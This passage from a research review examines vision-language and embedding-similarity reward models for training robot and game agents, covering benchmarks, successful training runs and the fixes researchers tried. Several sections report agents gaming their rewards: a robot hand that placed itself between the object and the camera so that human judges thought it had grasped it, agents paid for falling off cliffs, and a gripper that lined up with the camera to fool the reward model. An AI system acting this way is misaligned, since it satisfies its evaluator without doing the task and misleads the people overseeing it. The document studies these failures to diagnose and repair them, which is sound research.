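Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with a second benchmark, *RoboValue*. They recorded people remotely controlling robots through 35 tasks and making deliberate mistakes. After the same mistake, the operator carried on in some recordings, fixed it in others, and tried but failed to fix it in the rest. A model passes a recording only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage, including the final fall after a failed repair. No model tested without task-specific examples scored above 15.6 on failure and recovery, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.0 on tracking progress over time. The recovery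 test is strict, which explains some of the difference, but an agent learning to correct its own mistakes would need a reward that passes it.

### A clock gets a perfect score

Many papers report a measure that would hide these failures. Value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced with GVL, compares a model's scores for the frames of a successful video with the times of those frames:

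$$\text{VOC}=\rho\big((v_1,\dots,v_N),\,(t_1,\dots,t_N)\big).$$

Here $v_i$ is the score at time $t_i$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores always rise. The measure uses time as a proxy for progress. Liang and colleagues tested a control that returns the elapsed time without using the video. It got a VOC of 1.000, higher than every real evaluator, but detected no setbacks. It also gives every finished attempt the same score, so its scores can't be used to distinguish success from failure.

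*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that VOC can penalize a correct answer. Suppose a robot drops a mug and picks it up again, so that its true progress at five moments is 0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A model that returns exactly these numbers gets a VOC of 0.9, while one that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gets a VOC of 1 despite missing the drop.

Real models have this problem too. RoboReward had one of the highest VOCs among the specialized evaluators, 0.807, but was the worst of them at detecting setbacks. Liang and colleagues also looked at attempts in which progress fell at some point or the task was never completed. Robometer's output tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in 75% of these attempts, compared with 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

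A low VOC on a clean success still counts against a reward model, since the model's score should rise when nothing goes wrong. VOC can therefore rule out a poor reward model, but it can't establish that a model is good. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) keeps VOC for clean successes and adds a test of whether the model's score drops at a mistake and recovers after the retry.

Liu and colleagues instead play a successful video forwards and then backwards. Scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and their measure averages the correlation with this expected pattern across the two halves. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so it averages 0. However, a reversed video doesn't look much like a real accident, in which objects still fall downwards. A model trained on reversed videos, as Robometer was, could learn to recognize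 reversed motion and still fail to detect a dropped mug.

### When the camera misses the result

If two outcomes produce the same image, no encoder can distinguish them. One successful attempt in RRM-Bench-1K resembles the earlier example of a mug in a drawer. The robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the video of a front camera, which shows all of this. It gave 0.04 from the video of the robot's wrist camera, which doesn't show the bottle opener going in.

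Hiding the decisive evidence made 24 of 26 evaluators worse at telling rises from falls, and none could indicate that the view was insufficient. For the general-purpose models, this was partly because the Pair prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the video showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models still answered "closer" for 55–99% of the steps. With Sequence queries, which allow an unchanged score, their scores stayed almost constant. A prompt with a "can't tell" option might therefore help, but Liang and colleagues didn't test one.

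On videos from three synchronized cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for setbacks with Pair queries rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it received all three views. Robo-Dopamine, which has a separate input for each camera, also improved with the extra views. These results support the prediction that another camera can remove errors caused by a missing view. They also mean that accuracy measured with one camera setup may not hold for a robot with different cameras.

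### Agreement with human judges

People care about more than whether a robot finishes its task. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested whether reward models match human preferences between attempts by real robots. They used 723 tasks from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run policies on real robots. Each task had two to six attempts from similar starting positions, and an evaluator scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

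Tian and colleagues added up each reward model's scores over an attempt, ranked the attempts by total score, and counted how many pairs of attempts matched the order in the human ranking. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. They tested one prompted model, GVL with GPT-5, and two trained models, ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine. ReWiND learned from successes and artificially altered successes, while Robo-Dopamine also received a picture of the completed task.

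| Type of task | Share of pairs in the human order |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 0.72–0.77 |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools | 0.52–0.62 |

The method may understate the models' accuracy somewhat. If attempts differed in length, a slow one could get a higher total score than a quick one that ended equally well. The tool category also has only 47 tasks. Still, individual videos show the kind of error the models make. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching the bowl. It knocked the bowl with the lid, but all three models kept giving high scores. In another, a robot spilled some nuts beside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

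Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to training data that contains too little bad behaviour. Developers train policies to imitate good demonstrations and usually discard the failures. A reward model can then learn the signs that accompany success, such as a lid approaching the table, without seeing bad attempts that show the same signs. They argue that artificial failures, made by shuffling or altering successful attempts, are a poor substitute because they don't resemble the mistakes robots make on their own. They want companies and laboratories to release the failures they already record.

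Tian and colleagues tested the idea by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos of them raised agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing. On pouring and tool use, the gain came from also showing how the score should change during a bad attempt, which raised agreement by about 10%. No one had labelled the failures moment by moment, so they got these example scores by sampling several sets from GVL and keeping one that ranked a pair of attempts as people had.

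This is fairly weak evidence for the wider proposal. The experiment didn't involve retraining any model, and the examples came from the same tasks used to test GVL. It shows that a model can use an example of a relevant failure when given one, but not that a large collection of failures would improve judgements of new tasks.

Tian and colleagues also answer several objections:

- Pretrained models have already seen accidents on the internet. They reply that such videos rarely show robots and don't come with human judgements of the behaviour.
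- The missing information may be touch or force. They reply that people judged the same attempts without feeling them.
- A model could report its uncertainty instead. They reply that its rate of false positives is very hard to estimate without examples of failure.
- Engineers could write checkable rules. They accept that rules are useful but doubt that rules can cover everything a household robot might do.

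Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Robometer's developers found that adding failed attempts to its training data improved its rankings. But Navasardyan and colleagues found that five models trained specifically to detect robot failures all did worse across FailBench's sources than the general models they started from. Training on failures from a narrow set of robots and tasks may teach a model to recognize that dataset rather than failure itself. The case for training on failures is therefore stronger when the failures are varied and occur naturally.

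### Where embedding similarity stands

An earlier test, *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024), included CLIP and used more than 4,000 videos from a simulated home, Minecraft and the real world. The simplest videos show one action, and the longest show eight in a row. For each video, a model had to pick the right description from a short list.

The tests covered two embedding-similarity scores and one prompted model. The CLIP score was the cosine similarity between the average embedding of 32 frames and the embedding of each description. ViCLIP embedded eight frames together as a video. GPT-4o, the prompted model, described 16 frames in words and then graded each option.

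CLIP, ViCLIP and GPT-4o were all good at recognizing objects. CLIP and ViCLIP did worse on properties, such as whether a drawer was open or closed, and worse again on actions, such as heating an apple rather than just putting it in the microwave. In the hardest problems, the options contained the same actions in different orders, and CLIP and ViCLIP were barely better than always giving the most common answer. This was inevitable for CLIP, because its score used an average over frames, which doesn't depend on their order. GPT-4o did much better on short sequences, but its performance had fallen by about half at eight actions.

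In ViSTa, Wybitul and colleagues rescaled each similarity score using the results for the other videos in the same problem, which greatly improved performance. This favoured the similarity scores, because an agent that receives the raw cosine as its reward gets no such correction.

Prompted models have improved since then. In FailBench, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 0.69 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.77, and the models in RRM-Bench-1K are newer still. Both prompted and trained models still have more trouble withdrawing credit when an action goes wrong than recognizing a sequence of actions.

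Embedding similarity shows little sign of a comparable improvement. RoboValue includes one such score, LIV. The table gives its results beside those of the two best models tested without task-specific examples. Scores can be negative.

| Model | Kind | Understanding the state of the task | Tracking progress | Failure and recovery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Trained | 71.9 | 81.4 | 15.6 | 53.0 |
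| GPT-6.1 Sol | Prompted | 51.3 | 90.0 | 12.8 | 48.3 |
| LIV | Embedding similarity | −4.5 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

So far, the good results on recordings have come from prompted and trained models, so they don't show that a plain cosine reward works. LIV dates from 2023, and a similarity score from a newer encoder might do better. Training on robot data doesn't guarantee a better result, since both sizes of VLAC, a trained reward model, scored below LIV overall. None of these benchmarks tested a latent distance cost.

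## Training runs that produced the intended behaviour

Some agents have learned whole tasks with embedding similarity as their only reward, even though it did poorly on recorded behaviour. The best-known examples come from VLM-RM, the method Rocamonde and colleagues used to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel.

### Eight poses from eight sentences

The humanoid comes from MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Its standard task is to stand up, and the simulator provides a reward for this based on the height of the body's centre of mass, but none for kneeling or sitting in the lotus position. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one sentence for each of eight poses and trained agents on the plain cosine reward, without goal-baseline regularization. Training lasted 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps.

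A person then watched 100 episodes for each pose and estimated what fraction of each episode the humanoid spent in the pose. An episode counted as a success if that fraction was at least half.

| Pose | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees on the floor, without losing balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | Seated, knees on the floor and pointing outwards, feet inwards | 100% |
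| Standing up | Standing without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
| Splits | Side splits on the floor, legs stretched out | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Standing, both hands at the base of the hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | Standing, arms crossed and not just hands touching | 0% |
| One leg | Standing in balance with only one foot on the floor | 0% |

More work on the prompts and training settings did not help much with the last three poses. Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator, because the humanoid's feet are round. The other two poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish them from it. If so, a humanoid that just stands there gets almost the full reward and would gain little by moving its arms. Comparing CLIP's rewards for the two poses with its reward for ordinary standing would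 test this explanation.

### The effect of rendering

The perfect result for kneeling depended on how the simulator rendered the scene. With the original colours and camera, the success rate was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera pointing slightly downwards raised it to 100%. The body and the physics were the same in all three versions.

Success in MountainCar also depended on how the environment was drawn. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent with the default drawing. After they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, agents reached the top every time at most regularization strengths. In CartPole, agents achieved 100% success with the default drawing. These simple tasks are useful evidence because the simulator can measure success without a human judge.

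A real robot's camera already produces images like the photographs in CLIP's training data, which should help. An unusual-looking robot or poor lighting might still cause similar trouble.

### Model size and EPIC distance

Success on the kneeling task also depended on the size of the CLIP model. The success rate was 100% with ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model then publicly available, and 0% with each of three smaller models. Yet agreement between the CLIP reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size.

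The measure of agreement was EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. It compares two reward functions without training a policy on either. Some changes to a reward don't affect which policy is best, such as doubling it everywhere. EPIC first removes such differences and then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions:

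$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

The calculation is simple for the humanoid, because both the CLIP reward and the human label depend only on the image. Label each image 1 if it shows the pose and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the share labelled 1. Then

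$$\rho=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average CLIP rewards of images with and without the pose, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the rewards. Suppose 20% of the images show kneeling, their average reward is 0.30 against 0.26 for the rest, and $\sigma$ is 0.04. The correlation is then 0.4 and the EPIC distance about 0.55.

EPIC distance therefore measures how well CLIP separates the pose from everything else on average, but an agent seeks the highest reward. Suppose a sample has 500 images of kneeling, all with a reward of 0.30, and 500 other images. Of the others, 499 have a reward of 0.20 and one, a glitch, has 0.35. The EPIC distance is only about 0.05, but an agent that can reach the glitch and stay there will get more reward than one that kneels. Rocamonde and colleagues' claim that the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward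 "depends entirely on the Pearson correlation" is too strong.

The choice of sample also matters, because Rocamonde and colleagues took all the images from a single training run with the largest model. An agent trained with a smaller model would have sought out images that model scored too highly, and the sample probably contained few of them. This may partly explain why the smaller models agreed fairly well with the labels, yet agents trained with them did not learn to kneel. Another possible explanation is that learning fails until the reward is accurate enough.

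### How much the perfect scores show

For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues did four training runs and evaluated the saved policy that had the highest CLIP reward. The 100 episodes therefore all came from one policy. They show that this policy was reliable, but not how many of the four runs produced a good one.

If any run had found a wrong pose with a higher CLIP reward, selecting by that reward would have picked its policy, and the success rate would have been low. The five perfect scores are therefore some evidence against reward exploitation, at least for those poses and that amount of training. A user with no measure of true success could also select a policy this way.

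One of the researchers did all the rating, and the team acknowledges that the evaluation was basic and might be biased. They published videos so that others could check it. A biased rater seems unlikely to count a failed split as a success, but could misjudge a borderline case such as hands on hips.

The paper's abstract describes these rewards as "remarkably robust" if the model is large enough. The experiments support this in one respect, because the first prompt tried for each of the five poses was good enough. They do not show whether the reward would hold up under a much longer or more thorough search, which the paper leaves for future work.

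### Household tasks and phone apps

Baumli and colleagues tested a thresholded CLIP reward on a wider range of goals in two environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or put it near another one. On an emulated Android phone, it had to open a named app by tapping and swiping. One set of phone tasks covered ten common apps, and a larger set added fifty less familiar ones.

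The agents started from random weights and trained only on the CLIP reward, while the researchers also recorded the true reward. On goals held out from training, the true reward rose along with the CLIP reward. A gap remained between the two because the CLIP reward was sometimes wrong.

Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", by which they mean that the true reward never dropped while the CLIP reward kept rising. This test is narrower than checking whether the agent ever earned reward without doing the task, because an agent that did so in a constant share of its episodes could still pass.

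Here too, increasing the model's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded episodes, and agents trained with the more accurate rewards achieved more. Offline accuracy therefore seems more closely linked to training success than it did for kneeling, where agents trained with three models of different accuracy all failed completely.

Prompt wording affected results on the phone tasks, which is a practical problem for users. Baumli and colleagues could tell which of their four templates worked best because they had the true reward. A user without that reward might choose "Open the [TASK] app", one of the weaker templates, and never learn that another wording worked better.

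### Learning from one demonstration

RoboCLIP, which compares a video of the whole episode with a sentence or a demonstration, had its clearest successes in a simulated kitchen. Sontakke and colleagues gave it one video each of the robot moving a kettle, opening a sliding cabinet and opening a hinged cabinet. The trained policies completed all three tasks. Two established imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL, mostly failed even to touch the objects, although they received the simulator's exact state for the same demonstrations.

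The demonstration could also come from a very different setting. For a robot opening a door in Meta-World, Sontakke and colleagues used a phone video of a person opening a fridge. For pressing a button and opening a drawer, they used stock animations of a hand. Before any training on the true reward, the resulting policies scored two to three times as high on it as the imitation methods GAIL and AIRL did. The ratio is less impressive because GAIL and AIRL normally need many demonstrations and had only one here.

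In another experiment, Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a video in which a robot pushes a red button, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". A policy trained towards the resulting embedding closed a drawer better than one trained on a sentence alone. RoboCLIP performed worse when given several demonstrations of the same task. The researchers suggest that blending the embeddings of several successful videos may not produce an embedding that represents success.

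On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the arm trained with the similarity reward sometimes approached the object but did not finish the task. After further training on one demonstration that included the robot's actions, it completed these tasks.

### Tests from 2026

More recent papers mostly use CLIP similarity as a baseline or add it to another reward. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it as the only reward on ten tasks and measured success. The paper's own method learns a reward by prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose which of two images is closer to the goal, then training small networks on the answers. The table compares both with a hand-written dense reward.

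| Task | CLIP similarity | Hand-written reward | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straighten a rope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open a drawer | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Move a glass of water without spilling | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fight a spider in Minecraft | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
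| Shear a sheep in Minecraft | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Milk a cow in Minecraft | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Hunt a cow in Minecraft | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, each tested for five episodes at its best checkpoint. Agents trained with CLIP similarity as the reward fully learned three tasks, and at milking a cow they did as poorly as agents trained with the hand-written reward. In the drawer task, it is likely that one run learned to open the drawer and two did not, since the spread between runs was as large as it could be.

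Chen and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could tell if the second image in a pair was closer to the goal, using 100 pairs from each task. Guessing would get about 50 right. CLIP got 7 right for the drawer and 54 for the rope, yet rope training succeeded. Accuracy on these pairs was therefore a poor predictor of what an agent would learn.

In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller CLIP model, with 86 million parameters. Its similarity reward failed to teach an agent even CartPole. They then adjusted the image encoder during the agent's training, using a rule that requires no true reward: an image and its mirror image should get the same reward, but the same image turned upside down should get a different one. The agent then learned to balance the pole. However, the encoder was no longer frozen, and a person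 had supplied knowledge specific to the task.

In their main experiments, Koussios and colleagues first fitted the model to the true reward, so those successes don't show what pretrained features can do alone. The adjustment then reduced the EPIC distance from 0.43 to 0.28 in CartPole, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 when a robot arm had to reach a target. For both tasks, half the sample came from random behaviour and half from an agent trained on the true reward, so it lacked images that an agent might find by optimizing the similarity reward itself. Koussios and colleagues left out VLM-RM's humanoid poses because these have no well-defined true reward.

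In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added VLM-RM's reward to nine humanoid tasks that already had a task reward. This raised the average return, out of 1,000, from 257 to 654 for a simple balancing task and from 577 to 729 for standing. But it lowered the return from 822 to 294 for sitting and from 648 to 15 for running. Each task had three runs, and results differed widely between them, so the gains are less certain than the drop in running.

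Luo, Zhang and colleagues explain the running result by saying that no single image shows running. An agent rewarded frame by frame gets the highest reward by holding the pose that looks most like running, but running requires the legs to alternate. The researchers avoid this problem by scoring videos from several angles and giving extra reward for states like those in the best-scoring videos. The extra reward fades as the agent's behaviour approaches these examples. With this reward, the return for running was 749. Their version of VLM-RM may have been weaker than the original, because it used a network that predicted CLIP's scores instead of querying CLIP at every step.

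*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) also added CLIP similarity to a hand-written dense reward. A four-legged robot learning to walk to a target succeeded more often with this bonus than with the hand-written reward alone. The hand-written reward still defined the task, so the result supports similarity as a guide for learning rather than as a complete goal.

In these runs, the early promise held for some end states that a single image can show, such as an upright pole or a straight rope, but not reliably for drawers, and training failed badly for running. None of the 2026 papers used a CLIP model as large as ViT-bigG-14, so the newer failures don't refute the prediction that larger models make better rewards. Chen and colleagues used a ViT-L-14 and Luo, Zhang and colleagues used a ViT-H-14, and models of both sizes had already failed to teach kneeling in 2023.

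### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate measured at the best checkpoint does not show whether the agent got worse later in training. For example, an agent might open a drawer in every attempt halfway through training, then find a view of the closed drawer that earns a higher similarity reward, and finish with a success rate of 20%. The success rate at the best checkpoint would still be 100%. Plotting the similarity reward and the true reward together over the whole run, as Baumli and colleagues did, would reveal the decline.

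The success rate also doesn't show what CLIP rewards the failed episodes received. The humanoid failed to keep its hands on its hips in 36% of episodes. More training might have corrected these failures if their rewards were low, but not if they were as high as those of the successes.

Even the true reward can be high when the result is bad. In one sitting task, Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that the task reward was high when the humanoid sat on the chair's leg or the edge of the seat, because the humanoid was close to the chair. The true reward that Koussios and colleagues list for CartPole penalizes only how fast the pole is turning, so a pole hanging motionless below the cart would score as well as one balanced upright.

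## Training runs in which the agent earned the reward without doing the task

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The reward came from a model trained on people's choices between short video clips. The hand moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object, which fooled the people judging the clips. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. That experiment used no pretrained encoder, but agents trained on vision-language rewards have since earned reward in similar ways without doing the task.

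A low success rate alone doesn't show that an agent exploited its reward. The agent may have failed to learn because the reward was too noisy or hardly differed between good and bad behaviour. To tell these cases apart, experimenters need to track both the tested reward and true success during training. The tested reward rises without success when the agent exploits it, but neither rises when the agent can't learn from the reward.

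### Payment for falling off a cliff

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, used embedding similarity to reward agents for following written instructions in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player crosses dangerous rooms to collect keys and treasure. In the Minigrid task, the agent must touch several objects in the right order. In Crafter, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, the agent gathers materials and tries to survive. Agents rarely succeed in any of the three, so the team wrote a list of instructions for each game, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and rewarded the agent for following the current one.

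This reward has two versions. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest frame, and ELLM- compares it with the change over a recent stretch of play. Both use a CLIP model trained further on recordings of expert play with matching instructions, because the games look nothing like photographs. This training used 80,000 pairs for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma. Both versions keep giving reward for an instruction until the total reaches 2, and then the program moves on to the next one. Four frames that each earned 0.5 would therefore complete an instruction, whether or not the agent had followed it.

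To test the rewards on recordings, Huang and colleagues took recordings paired with matching instructions and altered them so that they no longer matched. They played the frames backwards, so that climbing down a ladder became climbing up. They negated the instruction with "do not". They also joined two recordings and their instructions, then swapped the order or cut off part of either the combined recording or the combined instruction. The mismatched pairs should have scored low, but they still scored high, even though the team had used similar pairs as negative examples when training CLIP.

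The agents then collected rewards from these false positives. In Montezuma, they received rewards in large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat easy actions that earned rewards, such as moving in a particular direction, instead of learning actions that needed precise timing.

The table shows how well the agents followed the instructions in each game, using a score that combines the success rates for the individual instructions. All agents received the game's own reward. The curiosity reward, DEIR, rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, regardless of the instructions. BiMI, the repair, is explained below.

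| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Averaged over the three games, agents with Pixl2R did 49% worse than agents with the curiosity reward, and agents with ELLM- did 41% worse. Agents with either similarity reward also did worse than agents with no added reward, although the difference for ELLM- in Montezuma was tiny.

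Exploitation probably accounts for only part of these losses. In Minigrid, the similarity reward often failed to register goals that the agent had reached, which is the opposite of rewarding it for goals it hadn't reached. Huang and colleagues attribute these misses to the game's abstract shapes. In Crafter, the fixed list of instructions itself hindered the agent because it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked. The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from Montezuma, where the similarity rewards fell short of curiosity by only 18% and 14%.

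In the game Crafter, too, testing similarity models on recordings revealed little about how well they would train agents. On held-out recordings, about 98% of the pairs that passed a similarity threshold were real matches, but agents trained with the same models scored about half as well as curiosity-driven agents.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding the wrong behaviour harms learning more than failing to reward the right behaviour. To test this, they replaced CLIP with an oracle, a rule that reads the agent's position directly from the game, so they could add errors deliberately. One version of the oracle left out the reward at $x$% of the subgoal states. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering $x$% of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing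 ones. However, a room has far more locations than subgoals, so the same $x$ adds many more false rewards than it removes correct ones.

A second oracle experiment in Montezuma shows a larger difference. All four agents in the table had a curiosity reward, this time one called RND. The learning score is higher when an agent collects reward earlier and more reliably over the run.

| Oracle reward added to curiosity | Runs that reached the exit | Learning score |
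|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays a little near each subgoal | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The oracle that ignored the order of instructions was the most harmful. Agents trained with it kept walking to the exit door, as the last instruction required, without the key to open it. Following every instruction would still have earned the highest total reward, but the agents got stuck on a smaller reward that was much easier to reach, and even curiosity didn't get them unstuck. An agent can therefore exploit a reward even when the correct behaviour would earn the most.

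Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no oracle as one whose instruction reward misses every success. On that reading, missing every success hurt the agent very little, because curiosity alone already solved this task. Without curiosity, the ordinary learning algorithm never reached the exit, but adding the correct oracle raised its success rate to 100%. A reward that missed every success would therefore have been as bad as possible for an agent with no other guide.

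They also offer a theorem. It treats the instruction reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much true reward the agent can still collect from state $s$. An earlier result splits the gap between the best policy and the trained one into two parts. One depends on how well the algorithm learns, and the other, the bias, depends on $h$:

$$\text{Bias}\le(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right).$$

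$V^*$ is the maximum true reward that any policy could collect from a state, and $\tilde V^*$ is the same maximum when the reward includes $h$. A smaller $\beta$ gives $h$ more weight. The left-hand sum is computed under the best policy $\pi^*$ and grows when $h$ is too low, while the right-hand sum is computed under the agent's own policy $\pi$ and grows when $h$ is too high.

Suppose $h$ is pessimistic, which means that in every state it is no higher than the best value found by looking one step ahead:

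$$h(s)\le\max_a\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big).$$

Then $h$ never exceeds $\tilde V^*$, so the right-hand sum can't be positive and only the left-hand sum matters. A single overestimate can break this condition. The right-hand sum may then grow with no easy bound, because the agent seeks out states whose value $h$ overestimates.

This is a plausible account of exploitation, but the theorem proves less than the paper's wording suggests, and the experiments support the claim better. The theorem compares upper bounds on the bias, and a reward with a higher upper bound doesn't have to produce a worse policy. False negatives also raise the bound, through the left-hand sum, and can break the pessimism condition. For example, let $\gamma=0.9$, and let B be the state just before the goal, worth 1, and A the state before B, worth 0.9. If the reward model misses B, so that $h(B)=0$, looking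 one step ahead from A gives 0, which is less than $h(A)=0.9$.

### Paying once, and less for common events

The fix is called BiMI, for binary mutual information. It gives one reward when the similarity passes a threshold $\hat q$ and then moves on to the next instruction, rather than giving a small reward at every step. BiMI sets $\hat q$ so that about 90% of recordings that match their instructions pass. This limits how many successes the reward misses, but not how many failures it rewards.

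The other half of BiMI reduces the payment for anything that passes too often:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{similarity}\ge\hat q]-p(l),\,0\big).$$

Here $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous training round at which instruction $l$ counted as fulfilled. The reward is 0.95 for an instruction that counted as fulfilled at 5% of steps and 0.40 for one that did at 60%.

With BiMI, agents received very little reward for falling off cliffs. BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid and raised it by 14% in Montezuma, but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. To survive in Crafter, agents must eat and drink repeatedly, and BiMI gives less reward for frequent events. Using the single reward without the frequency penalty raised the Crafter score by 14%.

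BiMI alone never outperformed curiosity alone. Combining the two did much better than curiosity alone in Montezuma and slightly better in Minigrid, but in Crafter the combination did worse than even the agent with no added reward. Removing false positives therefore made the instructions useful mainly when the agent was also rewarded for exploring.

### A gripper lined up with the camera

In a 2025 course project, three Stanford University students found a trick similar to the one from 2017. They first tested CLIP in a small grid world where a red triangle has to reach a green square. CLIP's reward was highest for the correct final state, but it stayed between about 0.53 and 0.58 for all other positions, so it didn't show the agent which way to go. The agent moved erratically and never learned the task.

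The reward in that case was too flat to learn from, since the agent never found a wrong state that earned a high reward. CLIP also failed completely in a simple taxi game. The students then used Gemma-3, a general vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, as the reward model, and prompted it with example images and suitable rewards for them. Agents trained this way succeeded in 100% of attempts in the grid world and 93% in the taxi game.

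They then used Gemma-3 to reward a simulated robot arm for moving its gripper to a red target. Before training, they checked how well the reward tracked the distance between the two, and found that the model could judge distance across the image but not depth. The correlation between the reward and the gripper's closeness to the target was 0.6 when both were equally far from the camera, and −0.2 when one was directly behind the other from the camera's viewpoint.

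The arm learned to exploit this weakness. When the students tested it on 100 random targets, the gripper finished close to the line from the camera through the target in more than 80% of the runs, but it came close enough to the target to count as a success in only 7%.

Suppose the target is 1 m from the camera and the gripper stops on the same line of sight at 0.8 m. In the image, the gripper covers the target, although it is 20 cm away. It looks 25% larger than it would at the target, so a model more sensitive to size could tell the two positions apart.

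When the arm failed, it missed almost entirely in the direction where Gemma-3 couldn't measure the error. This is good evidence that it was exploiting the reward, because an arm that had learned nothing would have missed in all directions.

To fix this, the students ran half of the parallel simulations with a front camera and half with a side camera. A gripper that only appears to touch the target in the front view visibly misses it in the side view, so the trick no longer earned a high reward on average. Success rose to 41%. Most of the remaining failures were near misses, since 95% of all runs ended within 0.12 units of the target and success required 0.05 or less.

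The experiment involved one task and one exploited model. Training took about 35 hours, so the students could do only a few runs. They didn't train the arm on a CLIP reward, so the experiment shows exploitation of a prompted reward model but doesn't test embedding similarity. The check before training may be the most reusable part. It needed only pairs of positions that differed along one direction at a time, not a policy, and it correctly predicted where the arm would go wrong.

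### A reward that rose while success stayed at zero

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tracked both the reward they were testing and true success throughout training. In their example, a simulated robot had to pick up a nut and put it on a peg. After every step, a prompted 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL, output 1 if the task looked finished and 0 if it didn't. Over five training runs, the reward from these outputs climbed steadily, but the robot never completed the task.

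The model's outputs on recorded demonstrations of the same task help to explain this. It rewarded 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was on the peg, but only 0.6% of the clips that ended afterwards. The agent earned more reward by stopping in one of the unfinished positions that the model accepted than by finishing the task, even though a false positive rate of 5.3% may look tolerable on recordings. Because the model assessed every step, the agent could stay in such a position and keep collecting reward.

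The repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model's weights alone and rewrites its instructions. A person supplies between three and ten successful demonstrations and marks when the task is complete in each. The program then works as follows:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at every possible moment, so that a demonstration of 100 frames gives 100 clips.
2. Show a second vision-language model a demonstration, the current prompt, its error rates and five clips that it got wrong.
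3. Ask this second model for a better prompt, and test the new prompt on all the clips.
4. Keep the new prompt if it scores higher, and repeat 100 times.

The score that decides between prompts is

$$\text{TNR}+0.01\times\text{TPR},$$

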